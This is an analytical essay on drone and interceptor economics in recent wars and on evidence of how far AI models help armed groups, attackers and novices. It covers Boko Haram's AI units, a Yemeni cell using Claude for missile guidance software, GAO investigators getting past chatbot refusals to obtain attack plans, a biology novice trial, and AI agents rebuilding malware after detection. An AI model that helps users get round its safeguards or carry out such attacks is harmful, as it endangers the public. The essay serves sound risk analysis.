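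The Patriot example is close to a worst case. CSIS found that the United States and the Gulf states generally kept Patriots for missiles and used aircraft, short-range defences and cheaper interceptors against drones. One such interceptor, the American Coyote, costs $125,000 a shot. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or explode beside an attacking drone, typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials reported success rates above 60 per cent, according to CSIS. If each interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a defender needs an average of about 1.7 interceptors, or $5,000, to stop each drone. The table assumes that Iran spends 1 per cent of its military budget on Shaheds, enough for about 2,260, and that a single Patriot or Coyote always hits.

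| Defender uses | Cost to stop one Shahed | Cost-exchange ratio | Share of US military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 114 | 0.9% |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 | 0.03% |
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | 0.14 | 0.001% |

To exhaust a defender that uses interceptor drones, an attacker would have to outspend it seven to one. These calculations leave out the cost of radars, crews and software. Interceptor drones also have a short range, so a large country needs many launch sites. The price of a Shahed is uncertain because exchange rates distort dollar estimates of what Iran pays for a drone built mostly from local parts, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The comparison also ignores the value of what the drone would have destroyed, such as a refinery worth far more than the $4 million missile that saves it.

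In a short war, stocks matter more than budgets. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, so stopping those 2,260 Shaheds with Patriots would use almost four years' production, however much money the United States had. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that defenders fired over 800 Patriots in three days during the first week of the Iran war. Fox News cites an estimate that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its stock. An attacker can thus cause a shortage of interceptors even when the defender has plenty of money.

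### AI in the interceptors

AI has made its clearest contribution in defence. Ukraine's interceptors carry cameras and small computers that can recognise an approaching drone. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), the operator only had to launch an interceptor towards the target, and automatic guidance took over in the final stage. This made interceptions much more effective and reduced the skill operators needed. The interceptors depended on a network of radars, microphones and cameras to find the drones.

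Fibre-optic cable solves much of the radio jamming problem for drones without AI, even though countering jamming seems to be the task for which AI is best suited. Both Russia and Ukraine fly attack drones that trail a thin cable, which carries the pilot's commands and which radio jamming cannot block. The cable does limit where the drone can go.

Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that cheap interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to stop a smaller share of all Russian drones. An early jet version flew at 300–350 kilometres an hour, twice as fast as the older model. Shooting down one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026).

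However, Meduza reports estimates that Russia's new drones cost several times as much to make as the old ones. Ukraine's interceptors had forced Russia to give up much of the low cost that made its drones attractive. Neither side's advantage lasted a year. Ukraine was the weaker side in this war and was defending, so the technology that made defence cheap helped it.

Strong states are copying both cheap attack drones and the cheap interceptors that shoot them down. The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed and rushed its own version into service in eighteen months. In *Iran war’s new defence lesson*, Stephen N R describes an American and Indian race to build interceptors for about $5,000 each. Hammes predicted that many cheap weapons would overwhelm a few expensive ones, but rich states can buy cheap weapons too.

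### What the sceptics got right

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubted early on that drones would spread military power more widely. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they challenged the assumption that military hardware spreads easily, stressing that advanced drones are hard to design and make and that drone operations need a lot of organisation and infrastructure. In *The Diplomat* (2016), they added that drones of the time were vulnerable even to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software. They thought even a country that obtained advanced drones would struggle to use them well.

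Their argument about industry has held up poorly for simple drones. Horowitz and Kahn report that Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each made between tens of thousands and millions of drones a year since 2022. Their argument about organisation has held up better. Ukraine's interceptors rely on trained crews, shared sensor data and constant changes to software and tactics, and CSIS considers this wider system more decisive than the hardware. The gap between ISWAP, which flies quadcopters, and Iran, which ran a campaign across several countries, is largely one of industry and organisation. The Houthis relied on Iran to narrow that gap.

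In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three common claims: that drones get past air defences and so favour attackers, that they narrow the gap between weak and strong, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They found no support for any of these claims in the wars in Libya (2019–20), Syria (2011–21) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), where Azerbaijan's drones were widely thought to have defeated Armenia. They argue that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, in which radar and missiles threaten any exposed aircraft. To survive, drones need the support of electronic jamming, other aircraft and skilled people, which richer militaries have more of. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, which also summarises these wars, notes that drones worked only for skilled, well-equipped forces facing much weaker enemies.

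Calcara and colleagues limited their study to large drones that fly for many hours and return to base, such as the Turkish TB2. Recent fighting supports their findings on these aircraft. American officials cited in Stephen N R's report said the United States had lost 69 military drones in the Iran war, each worth more than $20 million. If so, even the strongest air force cannot keep such aircraft safe over a defended coast.

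The finding does not apply well to drones that are not meant to return. A Shahed attack can succeed even if most of the drones are shot down, as long as enough get through. If defenders stop 90 per cent of 1,000 drones, 100 still reach a target. Small drones have also narrowed the gap between weak and strong actors, but only in that weak actors can now strike accurately at long range. Close combat has not disappeared, and Russia and Ukraine still need infantry to take and hold ground. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, judged that drones would not determine who won that war.

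### Ukraine as a test of Arreguín-Toft's theory

Ukraine is a hard case for Arreguín-Toft's theory, although his data end long before this war and he did not make the following calculation. At the start of 2022 Russia had about 146 million people and 900,000 active troops, while Ukraine had about 41 million people and 197,000 troops. On his measure:

power ratio = (900,000 × 146 million ÷ 2) ÷ (197,000 × 41 million) ≈ 8

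That ratio is well above Arreguín-Toft's threshold of 5 to 1, so the war began as an asymmetric conflict. (The same measure gives only about 4 to 1 for the United States against Iran, because it ignores money and weapons.) Russia attacked directly, sending armoured columns towards Kyiv, and Ukraine mostly met them with its own army. Under Arreguín-Toft's theory, the strong actor should win such a war quickly. Instead, Russia abandoned its attack on Kyiv within six weeks, and Ukraine was still fighting in October 2026. His coding would count this unfinished war as a Russian loss, so the theory's prediction would have failed.

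Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article might also exclude the war in Ukraine, because it leaves out conflicts in which the balance of forces moved dramatically towards equality. Ukraine mobilised so many people that by early 2025 the ratio had fallen to between 2 and 3 to 1 in Russia's favour, which it could do only because it had survived the first weeks. If Russia had taken Kyiv in March 2022, the war would have stayed in the data as a success for the theory. Leaving out cases in which the weak side lasts long enough to catch up makes direct defence look less effective than it is.

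Another defense of the theory, which classifies Russia's strategy as barbarism because Russia killed civilians and bombed power stations, does not fit the timing of the war. Under that classification, the theory predicts that the defender will win slowly. But Russia's long campaign against the power grid began in October 2022, months after the direct attack had failed, so the campaign cannot explain that failure.

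Outside aid explains Ukraine's endurance better than its initial survival. Britain and the United States had sent anti-tank missiles and trained Ukrainian troops before the invasion, but most of the heavy Western weapons arrived after the Russians had left the Kyiv region. Aid mattered enormously from then on. It fits a recommendation by Calcara and colleagues, who say an outside power can rebalance a drone-heavy war by supplying air defences and skilled people.

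Drones helped Ukrainian artillery find Russian columns in 2022, but neither side used small attack drones in huge numbers until 2023. Russia's mistakes probably did more to save Kyiv. It expected little resistance and invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops, roughly the size of Ukraine's active army, so the 8-to-1 ratio overstates Russia's initial advantage. Cheap drones became important later, when Ukraine was short of infantry and shells and needed another way to inflict losses on advancing Russian troops.

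## What AI models have given armed groups, attackers and novices

Drones show what cheap hardware does for weak actors, but we can infer little from them about chatbots and coding agents. The test for those tools is uplift, or how much better a person or group does a harmful task with AI than with the other means they have. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with those other means, because a group that builds a bigger bomb after consulting a chatbot might have built the same bomb with a search engine, a manual or an experienced bomb-maker. Most of the available evidence has no such comparison.

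### Armed groups in Nigeria and Yemen

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI is a July 2026 study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Its title, "God has helped us, and so will AI", quotes a former commander. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the movement's two main factions, ISWAP and its rival JAS, in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

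Both factions had set up specialised AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at between five and 20 people each. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the units as working behind the front line, where they put questions to the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and managed the paid accounts. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up.

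Islamic State operatives began teaching ISWAP to use AI in about 2023 and supplied laptops and subscriptions. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. JAS received training through other jihadist contacts. Former members said they used AI to identify and repair captured weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and logistics, protect their communications and afterwards review what had gone wrong. The models refused some requests, but trained members often found ways round the refusals.

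Insurgents adopted AI much faster than they adopted drones. The Islamic State was giving lessons in AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This speed still fits Hammes's rule that armed groups adopt what is already common around them, because chatbots became common much faster than drones did. Juelich concludes that other researchers have badly underestimated terrorist use of AI by looking mainly at propaganda, the part outsiders can see, and she seems to be right about Boko Haram.

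Interviews can establish that the AI units existed, since members of two rival factions described them, but they are much weaker evidence that AI made the factions more effective. One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. A commander might have reached the same conclusion from those losses without AI.

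Others credited AI with making their bombs more powerful. But Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI spreads between jihadist groups along the same routes that have long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge. A faction that was getting lessons in AI may therefore have been getting better lessons in bomb-making too, and its members would have had trouble telling which had improved their bombs. Former members may also misremember or have reasons to exaggerate. HSToday dates some training sessions to 2025, and if ADF Magazine is right, the interviewees had left by then, so some of their accounts are probably second-hand.

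The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died practising one technique that AI had suggested, and eight succeeded.

The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and HSToday adds that the study does not claim AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. That is hard to reconcile with a passage ASIS International quotes, which attributes "complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks" to several improvements working together. ISWAP has carried out such attacks, including one on four Nigerian army positions in October 2025, but people who left in 2024 cannot establish what AI contributed to that attack. The gains they describe look like the cumulative change that Byman and Subrahmanian forecast, although Boko Haram adopted AI less cautiously than the two expect of terrorist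 groups.

A second case comes from Yemen. On 1 November, StrategyPage's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026) reported that Houthi rebels were working on three AI-assisted weapons programmes with help from Iranian technicians. The story appears to derive from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic describes three such programmes but attributes them only to a cell in northern Yemen, and its account of the case mentions neither the Houthis nor Iranian technicians. The Houthis control much of that region, so their involvement is plausible, though unproven.

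The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the guidance software. Its members ran several copies at once and gave each a job, such as writing code or reviewing what another copy had written. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the cell's members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

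Anthropic found no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but it could see only the conversations, not the workshop. It also does not estimate how long human programmers would have needed. The cell already had hardware and expertise, so Claude seems to have filled a gap in an existing engineering team, which is real uplift of unknown size. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

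States use the same tools, and Anthropic's report includes more states than armed groups. Of its six cases involving conventional weapons, three were in China and two in Russia. One Chinese user, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Another user had Claude help design a surveillance platform for the intelligence service of Mali, whose government has fought jihadist insurgents for more than a decade. The platform covers all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can recognise a speaker's voice even after the person changes SIM. A government could use such a system against guerrillas or its peaceful critics.

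### Attack plans

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. Its investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

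All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with targets, timing and methods. Each platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with commonly known techniques. They judged the plans feasible after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, and the GAO thinks the same work would otherwise take weeks or months.

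The time saved is the GAO's main evidence of uplift, but it is the least certain part of the test. The GAO's summary describes no comparison group that did the same work with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is only a judgement. The investigators were professionals, and the GAO accepts that the time needed depends on the user's experience. A frightened or careless teenager might get a worse plan or give up after the first refusal.

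A single run on each platform is weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, so the success rate may have changed.

Nobody carried out the plans, and an attacker with a feasible plan must still obtain the materials, build the device without being injured or caught, and go through with the attack. The GAO did show that safeguards on the most widely used platforms could not reliably keep a determined user from getting such a plan. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Those cases do not establish uplift either, since many people planned shootings before chatbots existed.

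### Laboratory work

Uplift could matter most for biological weapons, because one successful attack might kill far more people than any bomb. But knowing what to do has often not been enough to succeed with them. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands in a 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

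The best evidence on whether AI supplies the missing practical skill comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Each person was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so those filters cannot explain the result.

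The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI looked more useful for growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62.5 per cent, and that difference was significant. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

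These results are compatible with a modest benefit and do not rule out a fairly large one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards, and their best estimate was that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made novices less likely to succeed, to 2.6.

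The participants' experience helps explain why the models' strong scores on biology tests did not lead to finished work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials that a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the weeks, the participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

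The trial removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face, since the researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials. But an attacker might be more skilled than these novices or have more than eight weeks.

The larger problem is the age of the models in the trial, most of which came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh week. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models, including the Claude Opus 4 that participants could use, had clearly tested well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published the same month, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological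 weapons, the one that concerns known weapons rather than new ones.

Anthropic's position doesn't contradict the trial. It rests largely on tests of what the models can do, and a company may add safeguards simply because it cannot rule out a danger. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with late-2026 models, so the finding that AI gave novices little help may be out of date.

Anthropic also published five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, not the amateurs who dominate public discussion of the risk, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. In one case, which involved only its weaker models, Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. In another, a newer model took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on dangerous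 viruses.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence of uplift is strongest in computer crime, where AI can carry out much of the attack as well as advise on it. Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

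Anthropic concludes that one person can now attack many victims in a campaign that would have required a team of skilled operators a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues predicted this expansion of familiar attacks in 2018. But the comparison with a year earlier is again the investigators' estimate, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much AI helps the average criminal.

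Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they combined AI tools into a working operation, and no longer for technical skill. Orchestration is also a kind of skill, but a single person can have it without an organisation behind them.

Governments gain as well. One of the most capable operations in Anthropic's report was Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its operators used AI agents to check whether security software had detected their malicious programs and to rebuild any that it caught. A defender who blocks such a program normally forces the attacker to spend time on a new one. Here the agents did that work, so each detection took up much less of the attacker's time.

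In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. Such counts depend on which attacks are discovered and whether investigators can tell that AI was used.

The centre's advice is sound for a single organisation but less reassuring for a whole country. Suppose good practice stops every attack and one organisation in 50 neglects it. A criminal group that can try 100 organisations a month will find about two victims. If AI lets the same group try 5,000, it will find about 100 with the same methods. Low-effort attacks matter most to hospitals, schools and small firms, which often lack the staff to keep their systems up to date.

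### Planning, production and software

AI adds most where it can do most of the work. Suppose that it can take over a share p of a task and does that share s times faster. The whole task then speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a task is limited by that part's share of the work. If planning is a tenth of the work in a bomb plot and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole plot goes only about 1.1 times faster, because building the device takes as long as before. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work in a computer break-in 100 times faster, the whole break-in goes about nine times faster. These shares are invented, but they show how the GAO could be right about a dramatic saving in planning while terrorism changes much less. The calculation covers only speed. A better plan could also prevent a mistake that would have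 led to an arrest, or lead someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have dropped.

Tasks also differ in how quickly an error shows up and how much harm it does. An AI agent can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again within seconds. A laboratory worker may wait days to learn that a culture has died, and a bad technique killed the fighters who practised it in Nigeria. Attack planners get almost no feedback until somebody carries out the attack. The cell in Yemen could test its guidance software in simulation as often as it liked, but it had to build and fire a rocket to find out whether the weapon worked.

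In physical work, AI therefore seems to help people with some skill more than it helps beginners. An experienced bomb-maker can recognise bad advice and try out good advice, which most of the novices in the Boston-area trial could not do. Boko Haram and the Yemeni cell are weak compared with the states they might fight, but before they had AI they had weapons, technical specialists and, in Boko Haram's case, foreign trainers. Computer crime is the main exception so far, because a lone attacker can use AI to do much of the practical work.
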